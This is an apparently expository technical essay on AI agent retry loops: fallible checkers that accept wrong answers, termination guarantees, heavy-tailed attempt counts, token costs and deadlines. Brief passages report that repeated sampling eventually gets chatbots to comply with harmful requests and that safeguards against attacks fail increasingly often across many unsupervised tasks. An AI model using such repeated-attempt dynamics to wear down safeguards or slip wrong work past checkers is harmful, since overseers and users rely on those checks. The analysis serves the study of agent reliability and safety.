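The theorem's weak point is its assumption that repeated checks are independent. A deterministic test suite gives the same result every time it is run, so f^t does not apply to it. Language-model judges can vary from call to call, but some wrong answers may pass almost every time. Zhao and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which each output has its own probability V of passing a check. The average of V^t over wrong outputs replaces f^t, and this average need not shrink towards zero as t grows.

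Suppose a fifth of the wrong programs accepted in our example would pass any number of checks. Then b is always at least 2 × 10^(−4), and at least 99.5 percent of the accepted answers are wrong, however many times the agent checks them.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured this effect with eight language-model judges. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct produced the answers, on the benchmarks MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions). Each check used a randomly chosen judge, and the majority verdict determined whether an answer was accepted. Under this rule, extra checks make accepted answers less reliable if they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones.

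On MATH-500, going from one check to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, a factor of 1.05, and of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, a factor of 1.03. The overall success rate barely changed. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, so a majority vote often accepted a wrong answer too. On GPQA, nine checks cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when the agent could draw 64 answers. Whether repeated checks are worth running therefore has to be measured for each kind of task.

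The experiments by Zhao and colleagues with GPT-6 Astra also include a fallible checker, a language-model verifier. They linked mathematics problems into chains of sixteen, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. When the model solved one problem at a time and the verifier accepted or rejected each answer, all 70 test chains were correct at every link. The number fell to 64 when the model solved the whole chain in one call, and to 65 when it solved one problem at a time with the full history in the prompt. These set-ups also differ in what the model reads, so the verifier may not account for all of the improvement. A result of 70 out of 70 is also still compatible with a failure rate of about five percent.

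A second test used the arithmetic chains described in the first section, with a checking policy chosen in advance to fail on at most ten percent of them. The policy checked every four steps. It failed on one chain in 100 and used 25.2 model calls per chain, exactly as predicted. However, a program again did the checking, so the result supports the formula for the number of model calls under perfect checks but provides little evidence about false acceptance.

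In the paper's error analysis, the language-model checker's acceptance behaviour differed between natural mistakes and mistakes planted in the answers. A developer who estimates f by planting bugs in good programs may therefore get a misleading number.

### What unlimited retries can achieve

Interest in false acceptance grew after early results on repeated sampling. If a model solves more problems with more attempts, a cheap model with many attempts might match an expensive one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programming tasks. The study used each benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker and a much larger hidden test suite to decide whether an accepted program was correct. It drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

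Many accepted programs failed the hidden tests. For example, one task asked for the positive numbers in a list. An accepted solution converted decimals to integers, but it passed the ordinary tests because they contained only integers. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. Since retrying doesn't change b/(a + b) on a task, more attempts could not bring these models up to GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

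Iyengar's formula includes the number of attempts. The probability that a loop stops on a correct answer within N attempts is

a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^N].

The second factor approaches one as N grows, so the ceiling is a/(a + b). Using 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar also confirmed a related finding by Stroebl and colleagues that wrong programs from stronger models pass the tests more often. The rate rose from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o.

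This is consistent with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often, because the pass rates above are percentages of wrong programs, while that finding concerns the percentage of accepted programs that are wrong. If the weak model is wrong on 90 percent of its attempts, the strong one is wrong on 10 percent, and the tests accept every right program, then those pass rates mean that about 12 percent of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, against 3 percent for the strong one. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, presumably because they are closer to being right, but it makes far fewer of them. f has to be measured again whenever the model changes. Both HumanEval experiments stop at GPT-4o, from 2024, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to current models.

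Iyengar's results also limit how much false acceptances can reduce the chance of success. Compared with a checker that accepts the same share of right answers and no wrong ones, they lower the probability of success within N attempts by at most N × f. With f = 0.001 and ten attempts, the reduction is at most one percentage point. But the bound covers only the chance of success, so a returned answer may still be untrustworthy. In our example with a = 10^(−6), ten attempts produce a right answer about once in 100,000 runs and a wrong one about once in 100.

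### Is an answer that took many attempts less reliable?

For a single task with fixed a and b, an accepted answer is wrong with probability b/(a + b) at every attempt, so an answer accepted at attempt 5,000 is no more suspect than one accepted at the first. But an operator usually doesn't know a and b, and, as the previous section showed, loops that have already failed many times are mostly on hard tasks.

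Suppose that b = 0.01 for every task, and that a = 0.5 for nine tasks in ten and 0.001 for the rest. About 2 percent of the answers accepted at the first attempt are wrong, compared with about 67 percent of those accepted at the eleventh. Stroebl and colleagues observed this effect on HumanEval, where the share of wrong answers grew with the number of attempts allowed. The share grew quickly for Llama-3.1-70B and much more slowly for the Code Llama models, a difference the researchers couldn't explain.

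*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives a similar result for tasks on which the checker accepts one attempt in N. If the checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is f(N − 1)/(1 − f). With f = 0.01, this is 9 percent for N = 10 and about half for N = 50. At N = 100, the acceptances are no evidence that the model can solve the task, because the checker's mistakes account for all of them. An operator who knows f can therefore treat a large number of attempts as a warning that the accepted answer may be wrong.

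Giving up early can also be worthwhile even if the attempts themselves carry no penalty. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct answer a value of 1, no answer a value of 0, and each wrong answer a penalty between 0 and 8. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in their main comparison. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, the same penalty gives a best limit of seven attempts, because from the eighth attempt on, the expected harm from hard tasks exceeds the expected gain from the remaining easy ones. If all tasks had the same a and b, there would be no such turning point, because every attempt would be worth making if a > 4b and none would be if a < 4b.

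### The same argument applied to unwanted outputs

The termination proof works just as well for a command that deletes the user's files. If a model has a fixed probability ε of writing such a command at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − ε)^n.

This tends to one as n grows, however small ε is. An agent that samples forever will write the command with probability one.

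Few people would be alarmed by this theorem alone. They would ask how large ε is, and ignore the risk if it were 10^(−3606). The theorem that the loop eventually succeeds has the same proof, so by the same reasoning it should not reassure them. The softmax bound is even less useful here than it is for success, because it gives a lower bound on the probability of every string, while a safety claim needs an upper bound on the probability of the harmful ones.

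A retry loop may stop before anything goes wrong, but rejecting an output doesn't undo what the agent did while producing it. Suppose each attempt is accepted with probability p, does irreversible damage with probability h, or fails harmlessly. Damage comes before acceptance with probability h/(p + h), by the same calculation that gave b/(a + b). With h = 10^(−6), this is about two in a million if p = 0.5, but one half if p is also 10^(−6). A loop on a hard task is more dangerous because it runs for longer.

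Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, apply the formula to agents that work through many tasks without supervision. If a safeguard stops 95 percent of attacks on one task and its failures are independent, the probability that it fails at least once in fourteen tasks is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51 percent. They warn that this result depends on the independence assumption. A lower bound on this probability requires only the weaker assumption that the probability of failure at each task is at least ε, whatever happened on earlier tasks.

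Wu and colleagues' own measurements show why even this assumption needs evidence. With a safeguard that starts afresh on each task, attacks succeeded in 2.9 percent of runs with five tasks and 6.2 percent of runs with either ten or twenty. A constant ε fitted to the ten-task result would predict about 12 percent for twenty. They note that the plateau does not imply a fixed positive probability of failure at every task. If that probability falls fast enough from one task to the next, the failure may never happen, just as a language model may never stop if its end-token probability falls too fast.

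## Is a finite expected number of attempts enough?

A loop can stop with probability one and still take infinitely long on average. Positive almost-sure termination rules this out by requiring a finite expected running time. In *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, Benjamin Kaminski and Joost-Pieter Katoen calculate the expected time by adding up the probabilities that the program runs for more than k steps, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first section found the mean of N in the same way. As k grows, these probabilities fall towards the probability that the program never stops. If their sum is finite, they must fall to zero, so the program terminates with probability one. But they can fall to zero so slowly that the sum is infinite.

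### An agent that adds as many bugs as it removes

Suppose a program has one bug. Each edit by a coding agent either removes a bug or adds one, with equal probability, and the agent stops when no bugs are left. This process is a symmetric random walk. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana use it as their example of a program that terminates with probability one but has an infinite expected time, and they trace the result to a 1921 paper by George Pólya.

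Let h be the probability that the agent ever gets from one bug to none. The first edit achieves this with probability 1/2. Otherwise there are two bugs, and the agent has to get from two to one and then from one to none. Each of these has probability h, since getting rid of one bug is the same problem wherever the agent starts. Hence

h = 1/2 + h²/2,

which rearranges to (h − 1)² = 0, so h = 1. The agent reaches zero bugs with probability one.

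Let m be the expected number of edits needed to go from one bug to none. The agent makes one edit, and with probability 1/2 it then has two bugs, which take 2m edits on average to remove. If m were finite, it would satisfy m = 1 + (1/2) · 2m = 1 + m. No finite number does, so the expected number of edits is infinite.

The share of runs that are still going after n steps follows from a symmetry argument. Take n even, and imagine that the agent carries on after reaching zero, so that the bug count can become negative. Once a run has reached zero, its count is equally likely to end above or below zero. It can't end exactly at zero, because it starts at one and is odd after any even number of steps. The probability of having reached zero within n steps is therefore twice the probability that the count ends below zero. Ending below zero means a net fall of at least two. A net rise of at least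 two is just as likely, and the only other possible outcome is no net change. So the probability of having reached zero is one minus the probability of no net change. If T is the number of steps the agent takes, then

P(T > n) = P(no net change in n steps) = C(n, n/2)/2^n ≈ √(2/(πn)),

where C(n, n/2) counts the ways to choose which half of the edits remove a bug. For n = 10,000, this is 0.00798, so about 0.8 percent of runs are still going.

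Half the runs end with the first edit, but an operator must allow a hundred times as many steps to cut the share of unfinished runs by a factor of ten. If the operator stops any run that reaches 10,000 steps, the average is about 159 steps per run. With a limit of one million steps, the average is about 1,595. Averaging more runs doesn't help, because the result depends mainly on the step limit.

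The result also depends on an exact balance between good and bad edits. If an edit removes a bug with probability q and adds one otherwise, the same reasoning gives a mean of 1/(2q − 1) steps when q is above one half, or 50 steps for q = 0.51. When q is below one half, the agent reaches zero bugs with probability q/(1 − q), about 0.96 for q = 0.49. An operator would need to observe a few thousand edits to tell 0.49 from 0.51. The softmax argument can't distinguish these cases, because good and bad edits have positive probability in all of them.

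The infinite mean also requires that the bug count can grow without limit. Suppose the agent goes back to the version with one bug whenever the count reaches M. A walk that starts at one and stops at zero or M lasts M − 1 steps on average and ends at zero with probability 1 − 1/M. The agent therefore needs (M − 1)/(1 − 1/M) = M steps on average, or ten steps if M = 10.

More generally, if a system with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities terminates with probability one, its expected running time is finite. As described in the second section, there are fixed numbers m and c > 0 such that the system, whenever it is still running, has probability at least c of stopping within the next m steps. Its expected running time is therefore at most m/c steps.

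### A finite mean can be any size

A retry loop with a fixed success probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, which is finite for every p above zero. Almost-sure termination and positive almost-sure termination are therefore equivalent for this loop, so proving the stronger one gives the operator no new information. Even the softmax bound of 10^(−3606) from the second section proves positive almost-sure termination, because it implies a mean of at most about 10^3606 attempts.

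### Can an algorithm decide whether the mean is finite?

Kaminski and Katoen studied how hard these properties are to decide when the program and all its probabilities are known. Their programs contain assignments, while-loops and biased coin tosses. They rank each question by how many alternations of "for every" and "there is" it takes to state it:

- An ordinary program halts if there is a step at which it stops. This is the halting problem, and running the program long enough will confirm a yes.
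- A probabilistic program terminates with probability one if, for every probability below one, there is a number of steps within which the program stops with at least that probability. This problem is Π⁰₂-complete, which places it one level above the halting problem.
- The expected time is finite if there is a bound such that, for every number of steps, the expected time added up so far stays below the bound. This problem is Σ⁰₂-complete and belongs to the same level, with the two kinds of condition in the opposite order.

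No algorithm can answer either of the last two questions for all programs, even with a device that solves every ordinary halting problem. With that device, one could eventually confirm that a mean is finite whenever it is, but one still couldn't always confirm almost-sure termination when it holds.

Deciding almost-sure termination is at least as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program halts on every input, which is harder than the halting problem. Given any ordinary program Q, we can build a procedure that picks a random input, with every possible input having a positive probability, and runs Q on it. This procedure terminates with probability one exactly when Q halts on every input, so an algorithm for almost-sure termination could decide this for any Q.

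The proof for the expected time uses a program that terminates with probability one. It simulates Q on one input after another and tosses a fair coin after every simulated step to decide whether to stop. Each time Q halts on an input, the program pauses for 2^x steps, where x is the number of coin tosses so far. The program reaches x tosses with probability 2^(−x), so each possible pause adds one step to the expected time. If Q halts on every input, there are infinitely many possible pauses and the expected time is infinite. If Q fails to halt on some input, the simulation never gets past that input, so the number of possible pauses is finite and so is the expected time. Deciding whether this program has a finite expected time is therefore as hard as deciding whether Q fails to halt on some input.

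Deciding almost-sure termination is no harder for all inputs than for one, but deciding whether the mean is finite is one level harder. It becomes harder still when a user can make choices. Suppose a user can ask an agent to extend its project, and each request has an even chance of making the agent abandon the project and otherwise quadruples the remaining work. A user who makes n requests and then waits will cause about 4^n steps of work with probability 2^(−n), which is 2^n steps on average. The mean is finite for every user, but it has no upper bound across users. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana describe a similar game between Hercules and the Hydra, and prove that deciding whether the mean is finite for every way of making such choices is harder than any problem in the ranking that Kaminski and Katoen use.

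These results concern programs in general, and many particular programs are easy to decide. *Deciding Termination of Simple Randomized Loops* (Meyer and Giesl, 2025) gives an algorithm for certain loops that multiply their variables by one of two matrices, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. It also cites an earlier algorithm for loops that only add or subtract constants, a class that includes the bug walk. For a plain retry loop, the answer is immediate. The operator's difficulty is usually that these algorithms take the probabilities as given, while an agent's success probability depends on the model and the task, and nobody knows it exactly.

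### The average success rate hides the hard tasks

Operators often summarise an agent by its average success rate over many tasks. If p varies across tasks, the mean number of attempts is higher than one divided by this rate. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.999 and the other half have p = 0.001. The average success rate is 0.5, and one divided by 0.5 is two attempts per task. But an easy task takes about one attempt on average and a hard one takes 1,000, so the mean is about 500. After 1,000 attempts, 18 percent of the loops are still running.

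The mean number of attempts is the average of 1/p, which is at least one divided by the average of p. The two are equal only if every task has the same p. One attempt per task can't distinguish the split set above from a set where every task has p = 0.5, because half the attempts succeed in both. With two attempts per task, both would succeed on about half of the tasks in the split set, compared with a quarter if every task had p = 0.5.

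The mean can even be infinite although every task has a finite one. Suppose p is uniformly distributed between zero and one. Averaging (1 − p)^n over all values of p gives

P(N > n) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

The mean number of attempts is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Tasks with p between 0.1 and 1 add about 2.3 attempts to the mean. Tasks with p between 0.01 and 0.1 are about ten times rarer but need about ten times as many attempts, so they also add about 2.3, as do the tasks in each further tenfold range of p.

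This loop would still serve most operators well. The median run takes one attempt, and 99 percent of runs finish within 99 attempts. With a cap of one million attempts, the average is only about 14 attempts per task, and about one task in a million remains unsolved. Most users would prefer this loop to one with a fixed p of 10^(−12), even though only the latter has a finite mean.

A run that has already failed many times is likely to need many more attempts. If the first n attempts have failed, the next one succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2). Of the runs that have failed 99 times, half will still be going after another 100 attempts.

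### Failure curves on real benchmarks

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used existing data to examine how p varies on two benchmarks. In the first dataset, the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, made 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. The second dataset recorded repeated attempts to get well-known chatbots to comply with 159 harmful requests.

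Earlier researchers had noticed that the average success rate over a benchmark, known as pass@k when each task gets k attempts, follows a simple curve:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b).

When most tasks have succeeded, the left side is roughly the share of tasks that still fail, so this share falls as a power of k. That is puzzling, because the failure probability on any single task is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues found that failure probabilities on individual tasks did fall exponentially.

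The explanation lies in how p is distributed near zero. After k attempts, the tasks still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k. If the share of tasks with p below x is proportional to x^b, the unsolved share must fall roughly as k^(−b). To make this exact, let the density of p near zero be C · p^(b−1). For large k, only small values of p matter, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp then gives

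P(N > k) ≈ ∫₀^∞ C p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C · k^(−b) ∫₀^∞ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C · Γ(b) · k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant that doesn't depend on k. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: a failure curve of this form requires a density of this form. The uniform distribution is the case b = 1.

The success rates in their data had the required shape, with many tasks bunched near zero. For most models, even the highest rate on any task was small, such as 0.01 or 0.1. The fitted exponents were well below one:

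| Models | Tasks | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | MATH problems | 0.194 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | MATH problems | 0.315 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | MATH problems | 0.370 |
| Six chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Harmful requests | 0.256 to 0.492 |

With b = 0.37, cutting the share of unsolved tasks by a factor of ten takes about 500 times as many attempts. On the fitted curve for the largest Pythia model, about 13 percent of the problems remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts.

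The exponent b determines whether the mean number of attempts is finite. The mean is the sum of P(N > k) over all k, and for large k these terms are approximately A · k^(−b) for some constant A. The K terms after k = K add at least K · A · (2K)^(−b), which equals A · 2^(−b) · K^(1−b). This quantity doesn't shrink as K doubles if b is at most one, so the sum is finite only when b is above one. All the fitted exponents are below one, so if the curves continued forever, the mean number of attempts would be infinite for every one of these models.

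Meta's Llama 3 8B was the one exception among the chatbots. It complied with every harmful request within the sampling budget, and its failure curve fell faster than any power of k. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves more generally that the failure curve falls this fast if tasks with small p are so rare that their density is at most C · exp(−c/p^α) for some positive c and α. The expected number of attempts is then finite.

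Exponents also may not be below one everywhere. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to report power laws than less tidy results. The Pythia models are also small and old, so their exponents shouldn't be used for current agents.

### How far can the curve be extended?

An infinite mean depends on tasks with p arbitrarily close to zero, but an experiment with 10,000 attempts per task can barely distinguish p = 10^(−5) from p = 10^(−50). The benchmark has only 128 problems. If p is positive for all of them, their average of 1/p is finite, so the infinite mean is a property only of the fitted distribution.

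Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that if an experimenter draws n attempts per task and records how many succeed, the data determine the average failure rate after k attempts only for k up to n. For larger k, distributions of p that give different failure rates usually fit the same data. Adding tasks makes the estimates for k up to n more precise, but extending the range of k requires more attempts per task.

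Their example uses n = 64 attempts per task. In one set of tasks, p is uniformly distributed, so the failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). In the other, p takes only finitely many values, chosen and weighted so that the number of successes in 64 attempts has exactly the same distribution. The failure rate in this second set eventually falls exponentially. As few as 33 values are enough, the smallest about 0.0013, and the mean number of attempts is then about 8.2, whereas in the first set it is infinite. An operator who makes 64 attempts per task therefore can't distinguish the two sets, however many tasks they sample.

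The uncertainty on real benchmarks varies widely. Singh and Singh used published results with 10,000 attempts per task to test how well 16 attempts per task could have determined the failure rate after 1,000. Even with unlimited tasks, the highest and lowest rates compatible with such data on MATH differed by a factor of 183 for Llama-3-8B and 2,612 for Llama-3-70B. With 64 attempts per task, they differed by only about three percent. Extrapolating from 64 attempts to 1,000 can therefore be reasonable, but the expected number of attempts depends on the failure rate after every number of attempts, however large.

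Their results also show that a few tasks can dominate the average number of attempts. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, one of 127 tasks had 13 successes in 10,000 attempts, while all the others had success rates above 0.2. That task alone adds about six attempts to the benchmark average, more than the other 126 combined. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 87 of 140 tasks had no successes in 10,000 attempts. For any one of these tasks, a success probability above about 0.0003 is implausible, so the mean number of attempts needed is probably at least 3,300. The data give no upper limit on that mean, and the softmax argument shows at most that it is finite.

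Researchers can narrow the gap by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of p. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one. It spends most of its samples on the hardest problems, which is sensible because telling a task with p = 0.25 from one with p = 0.75 provides almost no information about the failure curve at large k. But the forecast still depends on the assumed shape. When Singh and Singh tested beta-based forecasts from equal numbers of attempts per task, the forecast for GSM8K understated the remaining failures by a factor of more than 85. The forecasts for the other three data sets somewhat overstated them.

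*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) also fits beta distributions and finds an exponent of about 0.35 for several models on coding and mathematics tasks. Its formula includes a factor for the highest success rate a model can ever reach. If this factor is below one, some tasks have p = 0, and the loop doesn't even terminate with probability one on a randomly chosen task. Finitely many attempts can't distinguish such tasks from tasks with a tiny positive p.

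Levi shows that a different assumption fits the same curves. Suppose all tasks are equally hard but the attempts are correlated, so that k attempts count as only 1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ) independent ones, for some κ ≥ 0. With κ = 1, this sum grows like the logarithm of k, and the failure rate again falls as a power of k. With κ > 1, the sum stays bounded and some loops never stop. Differences in difficulty between tasks explain the Pythia data better, since the attempts were independent and each task's failure rate fell exponentially at its own rate. For an agent that reads its earlier failures before trying again, correlation may matter just as much.

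### When is expected cost the right figure?

Expected cost is the right figure when an operator pays for many runs from one budget and only the total matters. Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents and ends the run with probability p = 0.01, so a run costs $10 on average. For 10,000 independent runs, the expected total is $100,000 and the standard deviation is about $1,000, or 1% of the total. Cheap runs offset expensive ones closely enough that the operator can plan around the mean.

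The mean is much less informative about a single run that must finish. With the same p, about 5 percent of runs cost more than $30, and a user with only one run has no cheaper runs to offset that. Two loops with the same mean can also have very different run lengths. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, half the runs finish at the first attempt and 18 percent last more than 1,000. A loop with a fixed p of 0.002 has the same mean of about 500, but it almost never finishes at the first attempt, and 13.5 percent of its runs last more than 1,000. A user who needs an answer within a minute would prefer the mixture, while one who can wait for 1,000 attempts would prefer the fixed p.

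If the mean is infinite, even many runs don't make the budget predictable. Among 1,000 runs of the bug walk, about one should last more than 640,000 steps. A small pilot study will usually contain no such run, so its average will look modest. As the operator adds runs, longer ones turn up and the average keeps rising.

When tasks share a budget, an operator must also decide whether to finish every run. In the mixture, hard tasks take up 99.9 percent of the attempts. An operator who gives up after two failures uses about 1.5 attempts per task and solves slightly more than half of the tasks. Whether the remaining tasks are worth 1,000 attempts each depends on their value, which the expected number of attempts doesn't measure. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) studies how to allocate a fixed budget across many problems, and its analysis starts from the same power law for pass@k.

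### When the context grows, cost rises faster than attempts

So far, each attempt has had the same average cost, which makes the expected cost of a run that average multiplied by the mean number of attempts. Levi's cost formula rests on a similar assumption. The model reads the prompt once and writes k separate answers, so the cost rises linearly with k.

Many agents instead add each failed program and its error messages to the next prompt. Let the original request have A tokens and let each failure add g tokens. Attempt j then reads A + (j − 1)g tokens, and N attempts read a total of

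N · A + g · N(N − 1)/2

tokens. The second term grows with the square of N. With A = 2,000 and g = 1,500, ten attempts read 87,500 tokens, while 100 attempts read about 7.6 million. An agent that sent only the original request would read 200,000 tokens in 100 attempts.

For a fixed p, the average of N(N − 1)/2 is (1 − p)/p², so the expected number of tokens read is

A/p + g(1 − p)/p².

With p = 0.1, the expected number of tokens read is 155,000. The mean number of attempts is ten, but a run of exactly ten attempts requires reading only 87,500 tokens. Putting the mean number of attempts into the formula therefore underestimates the mean number of tokens, because long runs require disproportionately more. If p falls to 0.01, the mean number of attempts rises tenfold, but the expected number of tokens rises almost a hundredfold, to about 15 million. A provider may charge less for text that the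 model has already processed, but the total charge still grows roughly with the square of the number of attempts.

The calculation assumes that p stays the same as the context grows, which is unlikely. Error messages may help the model find the fault, which would raise p and end the run sooner. But a long record of failures may lead the model to repeat them. The agent's designer has to measure whether the feedback raises p enough to justify the extra tokens.

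When p varies across tasks, a growing context can make the expected cost infinite even if the mean number of attempts is small. Suppose the density of p is 2p, so that hard tasks are rarer than under the uniform distribution. Then

P(N > n) = 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

The mean is two attempts, and only about one run in 5,000 takes more than 99. But the average of (1 − p)/p² is infinite, so the expected number of tokens is infinite too. For a failure curve that falls as k^(−b), the mean number of attempts is finite if b is above one, but with a growing context the expected number of tokens is finite only if b is above two. In practice, the model's context limit keeps the expected number of tokens in the example finite. Once the context is full, the agent must drop or shorten older material, and each later attempt uses at most the tokens needed to read a full context and write one answer.

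## What do tail bounds and deadlines add?

An operator who has promised an answer by noon needs to know how likely the loop is to finish by then. The mean number of attempts doesn't settle this, but a tail bound does, because it limits the probability that the loop is still running after k attempts. If the success probability p is constant and attempts are independent, this probability is exactly (1 − p)^k. To keep it at or below ε, we need (1 − p)^k ≤ ε, which means

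k ≥ ln ε / ln(1 − p).

(The inequality turns round because ln(1 − p) is negative.)

With p = 0.05, the mean is 20 attempts, and about 36 percent of runs take longer than that. A 99 percent chance of success takes 90 attempts, and a 99.9 percent chance takes 135. Each further tenfold cut in the failure probability ε takes about 45 more attempts. For small p, the formula is close to ln(1/ε)/p, so 99 percent takes about 4.6 times the mean and 99.9 percent about 6.9 times.

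These modest requirements depend on p being constant. If p varies across tasks, the share of unfinished runs may fall only as a power of k, as the previous section explained. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports arithmetic experiments in which eight reasoning models had 32 attempts at each of 50 problems per type of task. On six-digit multiplication in base 7, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 14 percent of the problems at the first attempt and 84 percent within 32 attempts, whereas a constant p of 0.14 predicts 99 percent. On three-digit addition in base 7, a smaller DeepSeek model went from 8 to 98 percent, slightly above the 93 percent that a constant p predicts.

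The first-attempt rate is only a rough estimate because it was measured on fifty problems. If the true rate were 6 percent on every problem, about 86 percent would be solved within 32 attempts, so the first gap doesn't prove that the problems differed in difficulty. Still, an operator who set the budget from the measured 14 percent would have expected one problem in 125 to fail, but about one in six did.

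### "Eventually" and "within 90 attempts"

A finite run can confirm the claim that a loop will eventually stop, but it can never refute it, because the loop might still stop at the next attempt. However, 90 failures in a row refute the claim that the loop stops within 90 attempts.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, while a safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any violation of a safety property shows up in a finite run. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) observes that requiring an eventual response is a classical liveness property, but requiring a response within a fixed time "has many characteristics of safety". He therefore defines safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as the progress of time.

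That condition matters for agents. Suppose the deadline is 90 attempts and the model never stops generating on the third attempt. The loop never reaches its ninetieth failure, so no finite run shows a missed deadline. A deadline of one hour on the clock avoids this problem because the hour passes whatever the agent does.

A guarantee of success within 90 attempts with probability 0.99 allows for some failures, so one failed run doesn't refute it either. But many runs can provide strong evidence against it. If the guarantee holds and the runs are independent, the probability of five or more failures in 100 runs is about 0.3 percent. No such test exists for the claim that the loop stops with probability one. That claim could still be true if 100 runs were all still going after a million attempts, because p could be 10^(−12), which would make that result almost certain.

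The unbounded claim also has two advantages, which Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn describe in *Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games* (2009). It doesn't depend on how finely we divide a run into steps, and it spares us complicated time bounds. A proof that an agent eventually stops stays valid if we count tokens instead of attempts, or move the agent to a slower computer, but we would have to recalculate a deadline in either case.

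In *Finitary fairness*, Alur and Henzinger (1994) propose something in between. Fairness is the assumption that a scheduler sharing a computer among several programs doesn't neglect any of them. The usual definition of weak fairness requires only that the scheduler never postpone a ready action forever. A scheduler that makes a program wait one turn, then two, then three, and so on without limit meets this definition. Finitary fairness excludes such a scheduler by requiring that every run have some bound k, which need not be known, on the number of consecutive postponements.

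This small change simplifies proofs. According to *Finitary Fairness*, ordinary induction over the natural numbers is enough to prove termination under the stronger assumption. A result proved this way holds for every fair finite-state scheduler and, in a distributed system, for any upper and lower limits on the processors' speeds.

However, the finitary requirement sets no deadline, because the bound k is unknown and could be 10^3606. No finite run can refute the claim that some k exists. A retry loop also fails to meet the requirement. Suppose an agent answers requests forever and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.05. Each request gets an answer with probability one, but over an endless series of requests, streaks of failures longer than any given k will also occur with probability one, so no single bound covers every request. A useful promise about such an agent therefore has to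 include both a deadline and the probability of missing it.

### Deadlines in temporal logic

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, is a formal language for promises of this kind. The claim that the loop stops with probability one is

P≥1 [ F accepted ],

where F stands for "at some future step". The claim that it succeeds within 90 steps with probability at least 0.99 is

P≥0.99 [ F≤90 accepted ].

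If each step is one attempt, any positive p satisfies the first formula, while the second needs a p of at least about 0.0499.

When the transition probabilities are known, a program called a model checker can test the second formula by working backwards from the deadline. Let x_j be the probability of acceptance within j steps. For the retry loop, x_0 = 0 and x_j = p + (1 − p)x_(j−1), which gives x_j = 1 − (1 − p)^j. A larger system has one such equation for each state.

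Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.05 but also has a 0.001 probability of deleting a file that every solution needs. The equation becomes x_j = 0.05 + 0.949 · x_(j−1). After 90 attempts, the success probability is about 97.2 percent. It never rises above 0.05/0.051, or about 98.0 percent, so the agent can't meet a 99 percent target however long the deadline.

For an agent that handles many requests, one formula can contain another:

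P≥1 [ G ( request → P≥0.99 [ F≤90 answered ] ) ].

G means "at every step", so the deadline has to hold from each request, whatever happened earlier. This is stricter than answering 99 percent of requests in time on average. An agent that normally answers 99.9 percent in time, but only half once its context is full, violates the formula even if that rarely happens.

### What a cap changes

As the first section explained, a loop with a cap of k attempts terminates surely if each attempt finishes. The open question is then how likely the loop is to succeed before it reaches the cap. That probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the mean number of attempts falls from 1/p to (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p. For p = 0.05:

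| Cap | Probability of success | Mean number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64.2% | 12.8 |
| 45 | 90.1% | 18.0 |
| 90 | 99.0% | 19.8 |
| 135 | 99.9% | 19.98 |

Capping the loop at 90 attempts saves almost nothing on a task with p = 0.05. If p turns out to be 10^(−6), the loop stops after at most 90 attempts instead of an average of a million. But it almost always stops with a failure, because the probability of success within 90 attempts is only 0.009 percent.

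Research on cake cutting gives an example of this step from probability-one termination to a cap. The problem is to use people's answers to questions about their preferences to divide a cake among n people so that nobody prefers another person's share. An earlier protocol by Brams and Taylor always finishes, but the number of questions it needs has no bound that depends only on n. *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) presents a randomised protocol that finishes with probability one and needs an expected number of questions that grows at most roughly as n^30.

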